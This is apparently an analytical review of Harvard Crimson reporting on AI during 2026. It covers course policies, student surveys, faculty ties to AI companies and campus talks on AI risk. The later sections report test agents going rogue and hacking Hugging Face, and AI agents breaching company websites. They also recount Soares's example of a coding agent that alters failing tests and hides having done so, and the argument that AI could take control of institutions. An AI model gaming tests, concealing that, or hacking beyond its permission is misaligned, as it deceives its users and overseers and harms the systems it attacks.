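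David Deming, the dean of Harvard College, wants college-wide guidance on AI. Two days after the thesis review, he told a student government meeting that the college had to "move faster" and that the status quo "isn't really acceptable". Theresa Bartelme reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Deming Says Harvard Must “Move Faster” on AI* (2026) that the guidelines would probably begin in a faculty committee and be advisory. Deming imagined a "set of menus", ranging from how to enforce a ban to how to build AI into a course. He denied that he was encouraging AI use, but his email of 2 September had annoyed humanities professors by suggesting that writing-intensive courses accept or even encourage it.

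Bartelme does not mention how closely this resembles the FAS's 2023 guidance. That guidance also gave instructors an optional menu of policies, from prohibition to encouragement, and Stubbs concluded that it had failed to get them to choose one. Advice on enforcement would be new. Deming expected more oral exams and more checks on work in progress, which he admitted would be "resource intensive". But if nearly half of instructors still don't put a policy in the syllabus, the obvious question for Deming was why a second optional menu would work better.

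The most recent report on course rules, from 3 November 2026, covers the Extension School, which teaches most of its courses online. In The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Extension School Instructors Navigate AI in the Classroom Amid Decentralized Policies* (2026), Francesco Palma and Andrew Park found that instructors there also write their own rules, which override the school's general policy. An introductory biochemistry course forbids AI on all graded work, and the school's writing programme prohibits it even for brainstorming. Graeme Bird, who teaches quantitative reasoning, banned AI for several years but now lets students use it to explain terms and create practice problems.

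Palma and Park wrote that instructors saw little disruption to students' performance, but the evidence for this is limited. The two biochemistry instructors said that recent exam averages were close to those of five years earlier. Their students can't use AI in exams, so the comparison does test what students know, though only in one course. Bird's graders rarely noticed "blatant" AI use, but they could have missed less obvious use, and Bird had no idea how many students used the tools.

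While departments argued over bans, the FAS gave students access to Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, over the summer of 2026, and some courses built it into their assignments. All six students whom Aneline Gulie quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Students Put Expanded Claude Access to Use in Classes, Personal Projects* (2026) used or welcomed it. One preferred Claude because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over AI safeguards, one of the few times AI safety comes up in the reporting on coursework. Gulie quoted nobody from a course that bans AI, so the article doesn't show how such courses enforce their bans when every student has access to Claude.

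### What students admit

In April 2026, the paper's magazine published its own survey, based on 303 responses it had gathered in dining halls. On average, students said they did 34.5% of their homework with AI. Nearly 40% admitted to regularly using AI in ways their instructors might consider improper.

A random sample of 303 students would give the second figure a margin of error of about six points, but the magazine surveyed students in dining halls. The result therefore depends on which halls the reporters visited, at what hour, and who was willing to stop, and friends who eat together may also work in similar ways. The method can, however, reach students who would never open an emailed survey. The survey is good evidence that heavy use was common and that many students knew they were near or past the limit of what was acceptable. It can't establish that Harvard students do 34.5% of their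 homework with AI, because few people could say what share of their own homework that is. An average in the thirties could also come from a third of students using AI for everything or from everyone using it for a third.

*The Graduating Class of 2026* (Lemann and Ory, 2026), the Crimson's survey of graduating seniors, reported that 33% had used AI on an assignment without an instructor's permission, about the same as in previous years. Of these, 93% said that nobody had discovered it, and only 2.6% had faced discipline. Yet only 25% of seniors said they had cheated academically. If both percentages are shares of the same group, at least 8% of seniors had broken a rule on AI without regarding it as cheating. More seniors thought that AI had harmed their education (43%) than thought it had improved it (33%).

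Students surveyed at Dartmouth and elsewhere reported far more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves, according to *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026). They probably both conceal some of their own misuse and exaggerate other people's. Instructors have become more suspicious too. In 2023, about 51% of the faculty in The Crimson's survey believed that they had received no AI-generated work. By 2025, nearly 80% had seen work they suspected was AI-generated, according to *AI is changing how Harvard students learn* (2025), which draws on The Crimson's later survey. Only 14% were very confident that they could tell AI-generated work from students' own.

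That uncertainty helps explain the low rate of punishment. An assistant dean who had served on the Honor Council, which hears cases of academic dishonesty, said in April 2026 that the council does not pursue cases that would require guessing. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Will Harvard Continue to Lead the Charge?* (2026) reprinted the remark from a Crimson report. In the same report, Deming said a survey by Harvard's AI safety group had found that 88% of students used AI at least weekly. The 2024 survey that two of the group's leaders co-wrote found that 87.5% used generative AI at all. If Deming meant that survey, he overstated weekly use.

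The undergraduate association commissioned the 2024 survey, and the two AISST leaders, Jurkovic and Wu, wrote it with two other students. They emailed it to all undergraduates and offered 100 gift cards worth $10 each. To screen out careless answers, they included a statement about being abducted by an alien and told students which response to choose. Of the 326 students who responded, 273 passed this check.

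The 40% finding on extinction risk comes from 273 people, who were responding to the exact wording of the statement that AI company heads signed in 2023. Computer science students were overrepresented, and students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree, so the figure for the whole college was probably somewhat lower. People also tend to agree with statements put to them, and few students raised extinction themselves. When Hirabayashi and colleagues asked an open question about students' biggest concerns, nine of the 134 answers they sorted were about extinction, compared with 44 about lost jobs.

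The authors had an interest in the result. They recommended more courses on the future impact of AI, including its existential risks, which is close to what AISST wanted from Harvard. But they published the full questionnaire, the exclusions and how their sample differed from the student body, so readers can find most of the reasons to doubt the 40% figure in the appendix.

### The paper's own opinion

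The Harvard Crimson's Editorial Board welcomed the 2023 guidance in *To ChatGPT or Not to ChatGPT?*, published that September. It praised the university's "laissez-faire approach" and argued that the people closest to a course should decide its rules, since a policy that suited quantum chemistry would not suit a humanities seminar. The board wanted a limited role for AI in writing and accepted that clever students could use it without being caught. It did not discuss instructors who set no rule, though by Schisgall's count that month, nearly half the syllabi in four departments had none.

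Columnist Andy Wang disagreed with the board the same month in *Harvard's AI Guidance*, which called the university's approach "too reactive" and summarized the three model policies as yes, no and sometimes. The guidance offered instructors wording for a rule but did not ask them to explain it, and Wang thought students would learn more from the explanation. One course on the evolution of friendship showed students where ChatGPT went wrong by having them correct its answers to an exam question. Wang was also an associate news editor, so the column made a newsroom editor's opinion of Harvard's AI policy public, though the paper's impartiality rule does not obviously forbid a signed column.

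Wang's criticism has held up better than the board's praise. The Bok Center's current templates all contain a passage headed "Why this policy", where the instructor gives students the reason for the rule. They also include a question about how the instructor will verify that students understand their own work, an issue that neither Wang nor the board explored much in 2023.

By October 2025, the board had turned from instructors to students. The Harvard Crimson's *As Students in the AI Age, This Is the Choice We Face* opens with "Who knows whether generative artificial intelligence will transform our world". The board then argued that students must decide for themselves what their education is for. It told them to read the books and think through their problem sets instead of giving them to ChatGPT, and asked professors whether their assignments were worth doing.

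In the editorial, the board writes honestly about the pressure on students who came to Harvard for both learning and a career. But its answer to the problem of rules relies heavily on individual conscience. A student who takes the board's advice still competes for grades with classmates who don't, and hardly any of those classmates get caught.

The board returned to the subject on 9 September 2026 with an editorial on Deming's email. Andrew Shlomchik, an Editorial editor writing under his own name, cites that editorial in *AI Is No Siren’s Call* (Shlomchik, 2026) as an example of the pushback against the dean. He defends the long paper written without AI because it makes students stay with difficult ideas. But he thinks it reasonable to use AI on introductory problem sets, since a three-hour exam can show whether a student has learned linear algebra.

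## Professors' views, ties to AI companies and talks on AI risk in 2026

On 2 September 2026, the first day of classes, David Deming emailed Harvard College students about his plans for the year. One sentence in the email, about AI in writing courses, started an argument that ran in The Crimson for six weeks.

### Deming's email and its critics

In the Harvard College message *Starting a New Year Together*, Deming favoured a "barbell" approach of encouraging AI where it deepens learning and keeping it out of tests of mastery. For courses with problem sets, he wanted more supervised quizzes and three-hour handwritten exams. He argued that when bans can't be enforced, honest students don't want to cheat but fear falling behind classmates who do. For long papers, which won't fit into an exam, he would "modestly suggest AI acceptance, or even encouragement", perhaps with an oral defence. He called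 these proposals "thoughts, not statements of policy".

Deming did not explain why instructors should encourage AI in papers rather than just permit it, but he linked to a blog post that does. Its author, Kyle Saunders, is a political scientist at Colorado State University. Urundul and Binyamin (2026) reported in *This Year I Believe We Must Act*, published in The Harvard Independent, that Saunders thinks students who are allowed but not encouraged to use AI still worry that instructors will look down on their work. He wants to remove that worry and have students disclose what they used.

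The Crimson covered the email that day and the humanities faculty's objections the next. According to its later summary, those professors said Deming had overlooked key concerns about the technology. Anastasia Berg, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, and a Harvard graduate, told Urundul and Binyamin that if instructors can no longer set work outside the classroom, students lose hundreds or thousands of hours of reading, writing and thinking, and that in-class writing takes time from lectures and discussion. Her objection applies to Deming's supervised tests at least as much as to AI in papers.

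Unhappiness with AI extended beyond the humanities. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard AI Debate Heats Up* (2026) reports that in The Crimson's annual survey of the FAS, published on 14 September, two-thirds of 463 respondents thought AI had harmed their classes, up from 42% a year earlier. Some of those respondents may still agree with Deming that bans don't work, so the figure doesn't measure opposition to his email.

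Two days after the survey, the Crimson published *Artificial Education*, an op-ed by Jill Lepore, a professor of history and law. Lepore (2026) compared Harvard with MIT, where a committee of faculty, students and staff had issued a report on AI in August. The committee recognised AI's benefits for research but warned that many uses "deprive students of the opportunity to learn". It also found that some instructors were considering AI for research work they would once have hired undergraduates to do. Lepore thought Harvard's administration was oblivious to such concerns.

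Lepore's best argument is about what people lose when they use AI. She borrowed the "Waymo effect" from Daniel Hook, a publishing executive, who compares language models to driverless cars. Passengers notice the convenience of having no driver but not the loss of human contact. A professor who gives Claude an undergraduate's research task may likewise get a faster and better result, but the undergraduate doesn't get trained. Lepore added that Harvard lets any student or faculty member request $2,500 a month of Claude use while it lays off staff.

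Lepore also cited three studies of AI and thinking, and acknowledged that the research was preliminary. In the study most relevant to Deming's proposals, a team led by University of Pennsylvania researchers found that high school students did better in maths with ChatGPT but, once they lost access, did worse than students who had never had it. This supports Deming's call for supervised exams, which would expose students who had relied on a chatbot. But it casts doubt on his advice on papers, because an oral defence can show that a student hasn't learned something but happens too late to help the student learn it.

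Lepore's comparison with MIT is a little unfair. She compared a committee's finished report with one dean's initial thoughts, which she called a "policy", and she left out the handwritten exams and oral defences that Deming had proposed in response to the same concerns she had. But she had reason to doubt that the new guidelines would be based on evidence, because Deming had attributed his ideas to "emerging research" without describing any of it.

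At a student government meeting on 27 September, a student put a milder version of the criticism to Deming, suggesting that his email had urged people to take up AI. Deming replied that he was neither encouraging nor discouraging its use, and that as dean he couldn't take a personal position because AI was "happening whether I'm against it or for it". This seems to conflict with the email, in which he had favoured "actively encouraging AI usage where it can deepen learning", though he may have meant only that he was not promoting AI for its own sake. In her report for The Harvard Crimson, Theresa Bartelme quoted the email's line on writing courses just before his denial.

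Student opinion writers were less restrained. Shlomchik accused Deming, the dean, of treating fairness as the college's main purpose and of misusing Homer in comparing exam rules to the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast. By mid-October, Haidar (2026) had satirized the dispute in *Admin Loves Musing on AI. It’s My Turn*. He congratulated Deming and Harvard's president, Alan Garber, on "crashing into the future, full steam ahead", and gave his own major as "Applied Claude".

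### Advice to graduate students and graduates

On the same day as the satire, the Crimson published *How (Not) to Meet the AI Moment*, an op-ed by Juan Carlos Fernandez del Castillo, a fourth-year doctoral student in biophysics. Fernandez del Castillo (2026) asked which professors were taking their obligations to students seriously, and gave Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, as his main example of one who was not. By his account, Schwartz treats graduate students as slow and expensive labour and suggests that they move into more experimental fields, since AI can produce the same theoretical work for less.

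Schwartz's argument began with an experiment he described in *Vibe physics* (2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website. He supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle theory without touching a file himself. The work took more than 110 drafts and produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. He found Claude fast and tireless but so sloppy that he needed his own expertise to judge its accuracy, and he wrote that AI was not yet doing science from start to finish. *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), a post on a physics blog, summarizes his comparison of Claude to a second-year graduate student who never complains but needs close checking.

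Schwartz had already conceded the fact Fernandez del Castillo relies on most. The student wrote that only a handful of people alive could check Claude's particle physics as well as Schwartz could. If the checking has to continue, universities must keep training people to do it, and a plan to train fewer theorists would eventually leave no one who can. Schwartz's case is stronger if the need for checking is temporary. In March, he showed early-career physicists a slide that read, "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not" (Chua, 2026, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*).

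Fernandez del Castillo called the future of that gap an open question and thought it unwise to bet everything on the answer. That is sensible advice for a university, which can train theorists and use AI at the same time. But a student choosing a field has to make some bet, and gets little help from Fernandez del Castillo's appeal to "solidarity", his loose term for a commitment to common interests and a shared future. He wanted students to use language models where they speed up research or improve learning. He also argued that thinking and understanding are worthwhile regardless of what they earn, a claim that doesn't depend on forecasts.

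Two professors had offered graduating seniors more hopeful advice in May. The economist Jason Furman began *AI Is Not Our Destiny. You Are* (Furman, 2026), an op-ed addressed to the Class of 2026, by writing that when those students arrived in August 2022, the most advanced public language model was GPT-3, and they probably had no idea it existed.

The paper's commencement issue also carried an op-ed by Boaz Barak, a computer science professor who also works at OpenAI. By his own summary, Barak (2026) told graduates in *AI is a Meteor. Don’t be a Dinosaur* to use AI as much as they could, whatever their subject, and to hold the companies and governments responsible for it to account. He thought people overstated AI's water use and paid too little attention to the danger of concentrated power. A reader signing as Huck replied on Barak's blog that this was tone-deaf when good students couldn't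 find jobs and the average OpenAI employee, according to *Fortune*, received $1.5 million. Barak answered that he had written the piece after a senior told him that none of his friends outside computer science used anything beyond basic chat. Barak was advising graduates to use more AI while working for a company that sells it, though that need not make his motive or his advice suspect.

### Stubbs and Anthropic's trust

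On 22 October, Sebastian Connolly and Summer Rose reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) that Christopher Stubbs, the physicist who had explained the FAS's course guidance in 2023, had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had announced this the day before. On 1 October, the FAS dean, Hopi Hoekstra, had announced that Stubbs was stepping down as the school's senior adviser on generative AI.

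The trust exists to keep Anthropic to its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five "financially disinterested" members who can choose and remove some, and over time a majority, of the company's directors. The idea is that people who don't profit from the company's growth can choose directors who will put safety ahead of sales when the two conflict. Connolly and Rose explained this power and added that the trust advises Anthropic's leaders on AI's risks and effects on society. They did not mention the fact most helpful to Stubbs, that the trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest.

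Stubbs gave his reasons in the company's announcement. He said that he used AI in his research every day and saw what it made possible, and that as an educator he had faced some of the hard questions it raised. He added that, "as a grandfather," he wanted to help ensure that AI served humanity in the long term. He declined to answer questions and referred the reporters to Anthropic. An FAS spokesperson did not immediately respond.

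Connolly and Rose went on to list other people with a position at Harvard and a tie to an AI company.

| Person | Position at Harvard | Tie to an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics and astronomy professor; member of the FAS committee on generative AI | Member of Anthropic's trust |
| Douglas Finkbeiner | Stubbs's successor as FAS adviser on AI | Spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic |
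| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Member of the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body | Member of Anthropic's trust from January to August 2026, then its global affairs officer |
| Boaz Barak | Computer science professor | Member of OpenAI's technical staff |
| Michael Brenner | Physics professor | Researches AI for Google |

Stubbs helped the FAS get access to Claude, left his post, joined a body at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and handed over to someone who had just worked there. The article supports each of these facts but no connection between them, although readers will probably suspect that his new role was a reward. It doesn't establish when Anthropic first approached Stubbs, why he gave up the advisory role or how much say he had in the choice of Claude. He had helped secure access to several leading models, which makes a favour to one company less likely. The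 headline's phrase "Weeks after stepping down" is accurate, but it makes the timing look worse than the article shows it to be.

Stubbs remains on the committee that advises the FAS on generative AI while he helps oversee Anthropic, whose product the FAS provides to its students. Connolly and Rose reported both roles but did not ask in print whether he would withdraw from decisions that affect the company. They could have put that question to a specialist in conflicts of interest, even without answers from Stubbs or the FAS.

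Cuéllar's case is more troubling than Stubbs's, and it takes up one short paragraph. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment to the trust on 21 January and called the trust an independent body. By August he had left to become an executive at Anthropic, which the trust oversees, and the company wrote that the trust would choose his successor under its normal process. Trustees who may later want a job at the company have a reason not to annoy its management, even if they own no shares. One such move in seven months doesn't prove that the trust is weak, but it is directly relevant to the independence that Stubbs's new position requires.

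Barak and Brenner were two of the first three holders of the Catalyst Professorship, which Harvard launched in 2024 to encourage professors to keep up relationships with the private sector. Harvard therefore invited their ties to companies, and nothing in the article connects either professor to the university's purchases of AI.

The article ends with Harvard's enthusiasm for AI, including Garber's plan to invest $150 million in research and infrastructure, part of it for wider access to commercial models. Both this enthusiasm and the ties listed earlier could have arisen because AI had become useful enough for Harvard to want more of it and for the companies to want Harvard's experts. That is as plausible as the ties having caused the enthusiasm, which the article's order can suggest.

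Connolly and Rose did not quote any AI safety researchers or students. Someone who studies how AI companies govern themselves could have told them whether the trust has ever overruled Anthropic's management, and therefore how much power Stubbs's seat carries.

### Talks on AI risk

That autumn the paper also covered three campus events at which employees of AI companies discussed the technology's dangers. The first was a panel at the Berkman Klein Center on 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. In The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Francesco Palma reported a disagreement between Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Jackson Kernion, who leads Anthropic's human feedback programme. Archer put the chance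 of artificial general intelligence at zero. Kernion worried more about misuse than about runaway capability, and wanted any time gained by slowing down to go into guardrails and better measurement of the signals that reward models in training.

Kernion called recent break-ins by AI agents "just clear failures of alignment", then said that monitoring the agents would not have been hard and that nobody had been doing it. These are separate problems, because monitoring can catch an agent that breaks into a system but doesn't explain why it tried. Palma printed both remarks without comment. Of the people in the three reports, Kernion comes closest to being an AI safety researcher, and he works for one of the companies whose conduct was in question.

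At the second event, on 23 September, Furman interviewed Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, mainly about jobs. A law student in the audience asked the hardest question, about an American missile strike that had killed more than 150 people, most of them children, at a school in Minab, Iran. McCrory said he didn't know the details but that Anthropic took the risks seriously. Uy Pham's article in The Harvard Crimson, *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), included two paragraphs of context that readers needed to judge how much his answer left out. Members of Congress had asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped select the target, and the military system they asked about reportedly incorporated Claude.

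The third speaker, Dean Ball, is OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI policy. On 22 October he lectured to the Government department on humans losing control of their institutions. Diya Sreedhar, Samuel Kahn and Cole Mannion reported on the lecture in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball said that people in the industry expect AI to surpass human intelligence and take increasing control of companies and governments, and that they accept this as inevitable, whether or not they think it good. He rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy" and wanted people to use AI to extend their own abilities.

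The reporters described two recent incidents as context for the lecture. Earlier in October, a hacker had used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, including that of the household appliance maker SharkNinja. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents had gone rogue and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Ball expected such incidents to become worse, faster and larger, and thought governments would write much of the regulation of advanced AI during a crisis. The article doesn't include any question to Ball about the July incident, which agents from his employer, OpenAI, had caused.

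Ball's main evidence against inevitability was the labour market. He argued that someone who held the "silent consensus" five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than it has. This counts against people who predicted early job losses, but it is much weaker evidence about AI that exceeds human ability at nearly everything, which is the case the consensus concerns. A country could also have full employment while its leaders handed their decisions to machines. Ball admitted that he might be wrong and that, if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go. The reporters included that admission but quoted only Ball, although a professor from the department that hosted him could have tested his argument.

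None of the three reports quotes an AI safety researcher from outside the companies or a member of AISST. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California, offered such an outside view on 11 March, when he argued at Harvard's Science Center that nobody should build superintelligent AI. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, covered him at length in *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Crimson appears not to have reported the talk, though an article from March would be easier to miss than one from the autumn.

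Soares argues that developers train AI models on measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as users' approval, and that a model can learn to satisfy the stand-in instead. He gave the example of a coding agent that changes a failing test instead of fixing the code, apologises when the user objects, and sometimes does it again while hiding it better. In a chatbot this is a nuisance, but Soares thinks the same fault in a system that could improve itself would kill everyone. He wants governments to halt the work by controlling the specialised chips it needs. The step from cheating on tests to human extinction is the most disputable part of his argument, and a Crimson reporter could have asked Harvard's computer scientists about it. Ball also rejects a future in which machines take over, but he works for a company that is building more capable ones. The Crimson gave its readers his answer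 but not Soares's.

The Crimson also appears to have missed a study from Harvard's Kennedy School. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) works back from an imagined attack to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have allowed it. The researchers made nine testable predictions. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), one of them defined a major event as terrorism that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. He expected the cause to be either a poorly safeguarded model that a company runs itself or a model that anyone can download.

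The Gazette, the university's official news outlet, has its own reasons to publicise Harvard research. That autumn it also ran *One effort to safeguard humanity* (Larkin, 2026), on the "constitutions" that set out an AI model's values, and *Who’s in charge here?* (Simon, 2026), on a debate about keeping humans in control. But The Crimson had a reason to notice the pre-mortem, because it had quoted the researcher in the interview, Stephen Casper, in its 2023 profile of Harvard's AI safety students.
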